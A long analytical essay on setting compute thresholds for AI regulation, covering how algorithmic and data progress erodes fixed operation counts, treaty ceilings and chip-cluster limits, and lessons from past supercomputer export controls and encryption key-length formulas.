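In an early version of the paper, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The revised version instead compares the designs at two levels of loss (results given earlier).

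Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. That is about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. The 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

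If these curves are right, much of the efficiency gain came from companies training larger models with the same few designs, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives figures from the early version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for training runs that grew as they actually did (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155-fold for training runs held at 10^18 operations (doubling about every 13 months).

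Training a larger Transformer increases the measured gain over an LSTM, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to reproduce an older Transformer's abilities. A regulator following one capability will therefore lower the threshold too quickly if it treats the whole measured gain as a reduction in the compute needed for existing capabilities. Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids this mistake, though it is vulnerable to the noise described above.

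### How far the small experiments reach

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the result depends heavily on a small difference between two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction while holding the curve to its measured value at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The early version, extended to 10^23 operations, had given a gain of more than 20,000.

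Tuning is another weakness of the comparison. Researchers spent years working out how best to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling and shrink the gap.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the same effect in small GPT-style models at two scales. They divided improvements into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly in large runs. The first kind together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The second kind made the smaller models worse and had almost no net effect on the larger ones. This difference between scales fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't show how large the benefit becomes in larger runs.

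Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models also vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain, based on earlier work. Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with scale, but one puts it at 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other at 20-fold at 10^20.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and treats the single multiplier as conclusively refuted. The usual model is

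capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With this formula, doubling A always doubles capability. The paper's deliberately extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T. If a government capped training compute, capability would stop rising at T², however good the algorithms became. The alternative matters for a cap on compute, but the models in the experiments were too small to justify the word "conclusively".

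### What "2017 algorithms" could mean

A legal threshold of "the equivalent of 10^25 operations at 2017 algorithms" would be ambiguous. It could refer to the Transformer, which came out in 2017, or to LSTMs, which many language models still used that year. It also wouldn't specify how the developer divides the computation between parameters and data. In 2020, an influential paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, and in 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase both at the same rate.

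The table uses the curves and formulas from Gundlach and colleagues to convert each reading into a common unit, the number of operations an older-style Transformer with the better balance would need.

| Meaning of the reference | Equivalent of its 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 8 × 10^21 |
| Older Transformer, balanced as Kaplan recommended | 2 × 10^23 |
| Older Transformer, balanced as Chinchilla recommended | 10^25 |

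The lowest and highest readings differ by a factor of about 1,200. The LSTM figure is only a rough indication, because it extends the curves even further than Gundlach and colleagues did. A court would still have to choose one of these readings, and the statute provides no basis for choosing.

The choice of reference design also changes the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers building ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new. These models seem to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with an ordinary modern Transformer. The second result assumes that the twofold gain is constant, which the studies cited by Forethought dispute. Even so, a fast rate measured against an obsolete design doesn't show that developers are improving on current models.

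Even with the reference model settled, there are two ways to compare old and new algorithms. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short essay by Ho, discusses whether to measure the extra computation that old algorithms need to match new ones, or the computation that new algorithms save when matching old ones. The two measures agree only if the gain doesn't vary with scale. By the curves above, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much computation to match an older Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations. To match an LSTM trained with that many operations, the Transformer would need about 1/230 as much computation.

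A drafter could remove the ambiguity by naming a published training recipe, a dataset, a test and a direction of comparison. The threshold would then effectively be a score on that test, and the operation count would only be a label for that score.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains more of the measured gains than better algorithms do. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered or model-generated text, often tailored to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Byrnes agrees that data is important, and estimates that changes to the core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a tenfold gain in total.

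Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, the change from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computation, and the change in recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

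Together, the new data and recipe gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains gives 44-fold, which again overstates the combined gain by a factor of about three.

Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers gain a lot from choosing text carefully, while a large model can also use mediocre text. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became harmful with enough compute. Many changes to the recipe were also meant to keep large runs stable, which doesn't help small runs. Most of the datasets come from the same web archive, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of new text from paid experts or other models.

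Better data and better algorithms both make a compute threshold outdated by reducing the operations developers need. The distinction matters more for predicting who benefits and how long the trend will last. Anyone can use a published dataset, while a company that pays experts to write examples can keep them to itself. Gains from selecting better text are limited by how much good text there is to select. If much of the progress comes from data chosen for particular tests, the rate of progress will differ between subjects.

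### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill objects that laboratories differ in ways the data don't show, and that they consider the quality of their methods when deciding how much computation to use.

Suppose that tenfold more computation raises a model's score by 5 points. One laboratory has better methods that add another 5 points, so investors give it ten times as much computation as its rival. Its model scores 10 points higher. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods will conclude that tenfold more computation adds 10 points. If the best score then rises by 10 points in a year when computation grows tenfold, the analyst will find no algorithmic progress, although better methods produced half the rise.

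The error goes the other way if laboratories with better methods choose smaller runs. Ho accepts that this problem could have led the 2024 paper to overestimate the rate of progress by a factor of as much as nine. Ho and colleagues avoided much of the problem in 2025 by measuring the effect of computation within one family of models, but this left them with only 12 models.

Byrnes suspects that company figures also count some gains twice. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, and he included gains from running models more efficiently on the hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiply it by the growth in chips, even though only the number of chips has grown overall. For a threshold measured in operations,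 the rate should include only changes that reduce the number of operations needed.

### The case for keeping a single rate

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still believes efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods and the companies' own statements all suggest this. Byrnes replies that three commonly quoted figures, each three- to fourfold, measure different things. One is based on pre-training loss, Amodei's may include hardware engineering, and the third tracks the price of using a model, which falls largely through distillation. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it appears.

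A better defence is that the scale effect may matter little for current models. Apart from the imbalance that Chinchilla corrected, Gundlach and colleagues found a large change in slope only between LSTMs and Transformers, and leading developers are unlikely to return to LSTMs. If a drafter chose a well-balanced Transformer from 2023 as the reference, later improvements might shift its curve without making it much steeper. This defence would fail if the gains from mixture-of-experts designs or reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably do, since a model must sometimes succeed before a developer can reward its successes, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

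The error from ignoring scale also depends on how much computation was used to measure the gain. If the gain grows 1.8-fold with each tenfold rise in computation, a multiplier measured at 10^24 operations will be too low by a factor of 1.8 at 10^25, and one measured at 10^17 will be too low by a factor of about 95. A single rate is therefore defensible over a narrow range of computation, and anyone who sets one should state that range. For now, uncertainty about the rate is the larger problem, since the estimates of 3-fold and 60-fold a year imply gains that differ by a factor of 400 after two years.

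### An experiment at larger scale

In a review, Ho calls for repeating these experiments with more computation, as do Patel and Han. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old Nvidia chips, so a repeat could use much more.

A useful version would compare a Transformer recipe and dataset from about 2020 with their current equivalents. Researchers would train all four combinations of recipe and dataset with 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, tune each one properly, and compare them on the same tests in several subjects. At the 2023 price used earlier, 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, a run of 10^23 operations costs $250,000, and the whole set would cost about $1.1 million before tuning and repeat runs. Tuning could multiply that, but the total might still be well below the $100 million that lawmakers once used to define a single expensive model.

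If the newer methods give the same gain at all four scales, a regulator could reasonably publish one multiplier for each subject. If the gain grows with scale, the regulator would need a separate multiplier for each range of compute, and the trend would show how risky it is to extrapolate to 10^25. The experiment would also separate the effect of data from that of the recipe at a scale where Patel and Han expect the balance between the two to change.

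It would not show how fast post-training improves. To measure that, a company would have to apply its older and newer post-training methods to the same base models and report how much computation each method used.

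## Whether a threshold should fall, rise or follow the frontier

A regulator who knew the exact rate of algorithmic progress would still have to decide which way to move a threshold. People who want the threshold to match a fixed level of capability want it to fall. Those who worry about smaller developers, or who expect society to adapt to stronger models, want it to rise. Others would tie it to the largest training run so far.

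The table applies each policy to a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations. It uses the earlier illustrative rates: each year algorithms improve threefold, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, and the largest run grows fourfold.

| Policy | Threshold after three years | Strongest exempt model, in operations at the starting year's algorithms | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
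| Lower it as algorithms improve | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | $1.7 million |
| Leave it alone | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | $46 million |
| Raise it as hardware gets cheaper | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| Keep it at a fixed fraction of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 | $2.9 billion |

Lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve keeps it at the same level of capability, while raising it as hardware gets cheaper keeps it at the same training cost. No policy can do both, because the same capability keeps getting cheaper.

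### Lowering and raising

The argument for lowering the threshold is that a model able to help build a weapon is just as dangerous if it took fewer operations to train. The main objection is that the rule would soon apply to people it was never meant for, such as a university group with $1.7 million. By then it may also achieve little, because regulating another model hardly reduces the risk if anyone can already download equally dangerous ones.

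*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically. That would ease the burden on developers and regulators, but it would also exempt models far more capable than those the EU had in mind in 2023. Governments can ease that burden without raising the threshold by hiring more staff and requiring less of developers whose models carry less risk.

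The other argument for raising a threshold is that society may learn to cope with the dangers. Heim and Koessler think this possible, and for some dangers it seems likely, since software companies can use AI to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders eventually win, AI may be able to carry out attacks before anyone has secured the targets.

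Their reply concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. One failure of defence against such an AI would be enough. For lesser dangers, whether a threshold should fall, rise or follow the frontier probably depends on the danger. That is awkward for a single operation count, which can't rise for cyberattacks and fall for biology at the same time.

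### How many models cross a fixed line

The burden argument depends on how many models a fixed threshold will cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning project this from Epoch AI's database of notable models:

1. They project the total computation used for AI. Training records from 2017 to 2023 suggest growth of 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast suggests 3.4-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which yields 4.1-fold.
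2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They divide the training share among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assume that this pattern roughly continues. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training computation.

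They ran the model 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

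In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Linear interpolation between the projection's year-end medians gives 29 and two for the middle of that month, so the projection started well, but this test covers only a short period. Kumar and Manning also point out that their intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they fitted the model to data from those years.

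The database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low. But the EU won't regulate every model in the count, since some developers release only outside the EU.

By these figures, a single tenfold increase in the threshold would delay growth in the caseload by only about two years. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the median count at the end of 2028 would be 81 instead of 165, which is close to the count of 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026.

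Kumar and Manning count models rather than companies. If ten large firms release most of the 165 models, the regulator will have too few staff, but small developers may be unaffected.

### A line tied to the largest run

A threshold that follows the frontier avoids most of that growth. Kumar and Manning project that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight. Because the 165 is a running total, the 2028 figures should be compared with the roughly 48 models that would cross 10^25 that year.

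A rough calculation shows why the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays steady. Near the middle of the range, the largest run takes 16% of the year's training computation, so the total is 6.3 times the largest run. Models within a factor of ten get 90% of that total, or 5.7 times the largest run. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times the largest, so there are about 15 of them (5.7 / 0.39). Growth in total computation doesn't affect this count, because every quantity is measured relative to the largest run.

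The stability therefore depends largely on an assumption about how concentrated the industry stays. If the largest run took only 5% of the total, the same calculation would give 46 models. The 90% intervals for 2025 to 2028 range from six to 35 models. The actual number was seven in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Even so, a regulator can plan for a caseload in that range much more easily than for one that keeps growing.

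A threshold that follows the frontier can exempt models with dangerous capabilities. If a capability is dangerous in the first model that has it, it's still dangerous two years later when twenty exempt models have it too. In the median projection, three models exceed 10^28 operations by the end of 2028, which would put the threshold above 10^27. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt. That is 18 times the computation used to train Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, and the developer would also have five more years of improvements in algorithms.

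One company can also raise the threshold for everyone. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and the leading company's largest run used 10^26 operations. A rival's model trained with 5 × 10^25 is in scope. If the leader then trains a model with 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26, and the rival's next model of the same size is exempt.

Kumar and Manning suggest making the rule predictable by resetting the threshold every three months, based on the largest model that exists on that date. Developers would know at the start of each period which threshold applies. But some training runs last longer than three months, and the regulator needs an accurate figure for the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

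A frontier-relative threshold makes the most sense for examining whatever is new, but it's a poor way to control a known danger.

### Ceilings in treaty proposals

Most laws impose duties above a threshold, but several treaty proposals would ban training above one. Setting such a ceiling too high could be disastrous if the danger is extinction, so proponents of ceilings tend to want them low, with the power to lower them further.

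*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ceiling. MIRI's is 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues' is 10^25, and Miotti's and Aguirre's are both 10^27. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would take more than six years to cover the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest ceilings. Miotti and Aguirre would also cap a computer's speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. At Miotti's speed limit, a run that used all 10^27 operations would take over three years.

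*Taking control* (2023) recommended 10^24 operations as the starting point for a ceiling that a new international body, MAGIC, would update. Scher and colleagues chose the same number for MIRI's draft two years later, when it allowed more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 10^24 operations in late 2025 achieved what 9 × 10^24 had in late 2023.

Their draft, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, contains the two bans mentioned earlier, on training above 10^24 operations and on post-training above 10^23. The post-training ban is meant for the 50 to 100 models that had already used more than 10^24 operations in training by mid-2025. Governments can't stop people from running those with public weights, but they may be able to stop large modifications. Any run above 10^22 operations also needs advance approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree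 in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

The obvious objection to MIRI's ceiling is that it is below the computation used for models that people already run without catastrophe, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and a run that size costs only around a million dollars. MIRI accepts that today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but replies that nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take, and that algorithms would improve during the one or two years before a treaty took effect. People who worry mainly about job losses might want an even lower ceiling, since they would see any advance on current models as a problem.

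### Limits counted in chips

A limit on operations cannot be enforced on hidden computers, so Scher and colleagues would require every cluster more powerful than 16 "H100-equivalents" to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same task, or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second. A separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes makes it harder to train one model across many small clusters.

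The number 16 comes from the operation limits. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore train a small model quickly but would struggle to reach the 10^24 ceiling. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

A limit in H100-equivalents remains largely effective as hardware improves. A new chip that is twice as fast counts as two, so the work an unmonitored cluster can do doesn't grow. But if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the $500,000 cluster costs about $135,000 after five years, and inspectors have many more owners to track.

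Finding the clusters is already the weak point. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. They still suggest the limit might have to drop to eight chips.

### Who could lower the limits

The draft has no automatic schedule for changing its thresholds. Its technical body proposes changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director can change the operation limits or the cluster size immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

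That is far quicker than California's yearly advice to its legislature, but the veto is a serious weakness. If one of the two countries had become better at training with little computation, it would gain from blocking a lower ceiling, and the old limit would return after a month. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same operation and cluster limits as the November 2025 draft.

### Restricting research

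Scher and colleagues don't expect to lower the ceiling indefinitely, because they would also slow the progress that makes lowering it necessary. They would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and faster AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision, but the rest would be illegal, as would funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

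They argue that if the threefold yearly rate continues, inspectors will have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep catching the same capability, until they are monitoring ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that no ceiling would affect it.

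They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and several of the objections are ones they raise themselves:

- Detection would be hard. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, whom governments could interview and track. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few of them and commonly available hardware.
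- The law is unsettled. The closest American precedent treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have tested whether that rule violates freedom of speech.
- A government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

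Barnett, who also worked on the draft, adds that limits on human researchers would do much less once AI systems could do the research. The ban's scope is also hard to define, because a better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one. If better data explains much of recent progress, the ban has to cover people who select and write text as well as those who design algorithms.

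The ban may also be less necessary than the threefold rate implies. In the small experiments described earlier, efficiency improved only about 1.9-fold a year for training runs of a fixed size, far more slowly than for runs that kept growing. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a ceiling on computation would itself slow much of the progress, which would delay the problem but not remove it.

### When no number can be enforced

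A ceiling works only while dangerous training needs a cluster that somebody can monitor. In Barnett's limiting case, mentioned earlier, that training fits on a single consumer graphics card. Enforcement would fail well before that, once dangerous training fits on clusters the treaty doesn't cover.

The time until then is

t = ln(L / E) / ln(a).

L is the number of operations that dangerous training takes today, E is the number that unmonitored hardware can perform in the time available, and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, and an H100 is three to ten times as fast as most consumer hardware. If the factor is five, one home computer can perform about 6 × 10^21 operations a year.

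The table shows how long it would be before a year of training on each kind of hardware is enough to produce a dangerous model, if danger begins exactly at the ceiling.

| Ceiling | 16 H100s, threefold progress | 16 H100s, tenfold progress | One home computer, threefold | One home computer, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 8 months | 4 months | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^25 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
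| 10^27 | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 10.9 years | 5.2 years |

If danger begins at ten times the ceiling, the times are 2.1 years longer at the slower rate and one year longer at the faster rate. The times for a home computer are rougher estimates. Home computers are getting faster, which shortens the wait, but most have too little memory to train a large model.

Lowering the limit on cluster size gains little time. Cutting it from 16 chips to eight gains about eight months at threefold progress and four at tenfold. Cutting it to one chip gains 2.5 years or 1.2 years, but inspectors would then be looking for individual chips. Evaders who pooled ten permitted clusters would bring the date forward by 2.1 years at threefold progress or one year at tenfold. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that, because of such methods, even fairly small data centres might need monitoring. Barnett suggests that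 internet providers could look for the data transfers between clusters, though a competent group might hide them.

Slowing the research makes a much larger difference. If restrictions reduced progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a ceiling of 10^25 would hold for about 16 years instead of 2.7. This is the strongest reason for pairing a ceiling with limits on research, whatever their drawbacks. One undetected discovery as large as the Transformer would still shorten that time, because it would cut the compute needed by a factor of seven at once.

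The same reasoning counts against relying on a ceiling for very long. If dangerous training will eventually fit on a home computer, a treaty can only delay such training, and its value depends on what people do with the added time.

### Evidence that would settle the direction

The choice between a falling and a rising threshold depends mostly on two delays. The first is how long models below the threshold, which are exempt, take to match a dangerous capability after it appears at the frontier. The second is how long defenders need to reduce the danger. If exempt models catch up after 18 months and hospitals and power companies can fix the relevant software flaws in six, the threshold can safely stay where it is or rise. If exempt models catch up in the same 18 months but stockpiling vaccines against a new pathogen takes five years, the threshold has to fall. Regulators could measure the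 first delay by testing the strongest exempt models every few months, and estimate the second from exercises and past incidents.

The burden argument depends instead on how many separate companies cross the threshold, how large they are, and how many hours of work each model requires from them and the regulator. The case for a frontier-relative line depends on whether new dangers keep appearing first in the top dozen or so models. GPT-5 did better than its predecessor with less pre-training, which suggests that they may not always do so.

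Barnett doubts that evidence of this kind will arrive in time. Nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, and a developer can't prove to other countries that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. A regulator who sets a threshold too low loses some benefits but can raise it later, while one who sets it too high may discover the mistake only after a dangerous model exists.

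That is a good reason to lean towards a lower number when the possible harm is irreversible, but on its own it would justify any number, however small. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10^22 operations partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and a much lower threshold would be impractical because small clusters are hard to find.

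## What computer export controls and encryption key lengths show

Governments and engineers were setting numerical thresholds that better hardware could make obsolete long before there were AI laws. Since the 1980s, the US government has limited the speed of computers that companies may export without a licence, and officials have revised the limit many times. Cryptographers have to choose encryption keys long enough that attackers won't be able to guess them for decades, and some calculate the length from a published formula. Comparing the two fields provides evidence on whether it works better to have officials revise a threshold or to set it by a stated rule.

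### The speed limits from 1984 to 2006

The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports jointly, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded by the US Commerce Department. From 1991, officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed that defined a supercomputer until 1994, and after that the speed above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

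| Date of the change | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million floating-point operations per second, roughly 100 MTOPS |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 Weighted TeraFlops |

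From 1984 to 2002, the limit rose about 1,900-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 19 months. Chips' computing power was commonly said to double every 18 months. But officials raised the limit unevenly. It only doubled in the first seven years and rose almost sevenfold in the last 17 months.

Goodman and colleagues found that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure had built up. By the early 1990s, the law treated makers of desktop workstations as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but agreed to 1,500 in talks with Japan.

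An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government kept revising them by hand.

The unit for the export limits also changed in 2006, to the Weighted TeraFlop. One Weighted TeraFlop is a trillion floating-point operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits, with more weight for the vector processors typical of purpose-built supercomputers. The old and new limits are therefore hard to compare directly.

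### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted the sale of individual AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992.

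Nvidia responded with versions for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. In October 2023, the department dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. The controls also covered chips that scored as low as 1,600 if they had enough processing power per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 and fell just outside the new limits.

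The department kept the limit at 4,800, although Nvidia's newer H100 scored more than three times as much. In the 1990s, officials raised the limit on computer exports so that companies could keep selling ordinary computers. With a fixed limit, the gap between the chips China may buy and the best ones grows every year.

Both MTOPS and the chip score adjust for the bit length of the numbers being processed. An 8-bit operation counts half as much toward the chip score as a 16-bit one, so a chip that runs twice as fast in the 8-bit format gets no higher score. Export officials have long used such conversions between formats, but the EU's count of training operations has none.

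### A lower bound and an upper bound

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether a limit made sense. Its lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer whose spread nobody can control, because a limit below that speed would fail and discredit the whole policy. A machine is hard to control if it is small, cheap to expand, made in large numbers and sold through many dealers, and they assumed that a new model becomes that hard to control within two years of its launch.

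The upper bound comes from asking engineers, for each dangerous use, how small a computer could do the job. The limit has to stay below the computing power needed for the least demanding use that still requires a controllable machine. Otherwise, the policy fails to restrict that use.

In mid-1995, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. Important military uses, such as developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, started at around 7,000, so any limit between the two was defensible. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,600 in 1997, more than the first of these uses required. A second group, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would exceed the requirements of most of that group as well.

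The controls could no longer prevent many military uses of computers. Of the roughly 600 military research and testing applications in the study, a large share needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Anyone could buy enough computing power to design a basic nuclear weapon, so the traditional reason for the controls no longer justified them.

The upper bound can also move. The computing power needed for a given job never rises, and it falls as people find better algorithms. Goodman and colleagues thought this happened more slowly than hardware improved, but they wanted officials to recheck both bounds at least once a year.

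They were less sure about clusters of ordinary computers, which they considered only briefly. A licence rule for single machines can't stop a buyer from assembling a fast cluster from machines that are each below the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later counted such clusters as high-performance computers.

### What the auditors found

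The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed several of these revisions and criticised the reasoning each time. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO examined the 1996 increase, which the government had based on the Stanford study. GAO concluded that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. Goodman and colleagues, who had about three months for the work, had already said that they couldn't review the applications comprehensively.

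Congress had by then required the executive branch to submit a report justifying each increase in the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the requirements. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase was inadequately justified. The President's report acknowledged that foreign countries could build clusters, but it did not cover all the military uses of computers at the new speeds.

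The next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, relied on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would soon be widely available. When GAO auditors checked in 2002, only one of the ten companies they surveyed had such a server, IT World Canada reported. The auditors called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's justification again fell short of the legal requirements Congress had set.

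Officials could revise a threshold quickly, and raised it five times between July 1999 and January 2002, but they were much worse at justifying the new numbers. They focused mostly on the lower bound, for which computer makers could supply sales figures and product plans, and neglected the upper bound, which depended on military analysis that no company had a reason to provide. Officials had to give reasons, which created a useful public record but didn't stop any of these increases.

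### A formula for key lengths

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1977, the US government introduced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had 56-bit keys. No published method breaks it much faster than trying the keys one by one, which takes 2^55 attempts on average.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) define security by comparison with DES, which they assume gave businesses adequate protection until 1982, when its first five-year review was due. Breaking a DES key took about 500,000 "Mips-years", where one Mips-year is a year's work by a standard computer of the late 1970s. By their standard, a key is adequate in a later year if breaking it would be as far out of an attacker's reach as breaking a DES key was in 1982.

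The effort that counts as out of reach in year y is

IMY(y) = 500,000 × 2^(12(y − 1982)/18) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips-years.

The first power of two reflects hardware, since they assume that a dollar buys twice as much computation every 18 months. The second reflects attackers' budgets, which they assume double every ten years, as the US economy did in the dollars of the day. For 2026, the calculation is:

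1. Hardware has improved for 44 years, which gives 44 × 12/18 = 29.3 doublings.
2. Budgets have grown for 44 years, which gives 4.4 doublings.
3. The total is 33.7 doublings, a factor of 1.4 × 10^10, so the effort out of reach is 7.1 × 10^15 Mips-years.
4. Each doubling requires one more bit, so the key needs 56 + 33.7 = 89.7 bits, or 90 after rounding up.

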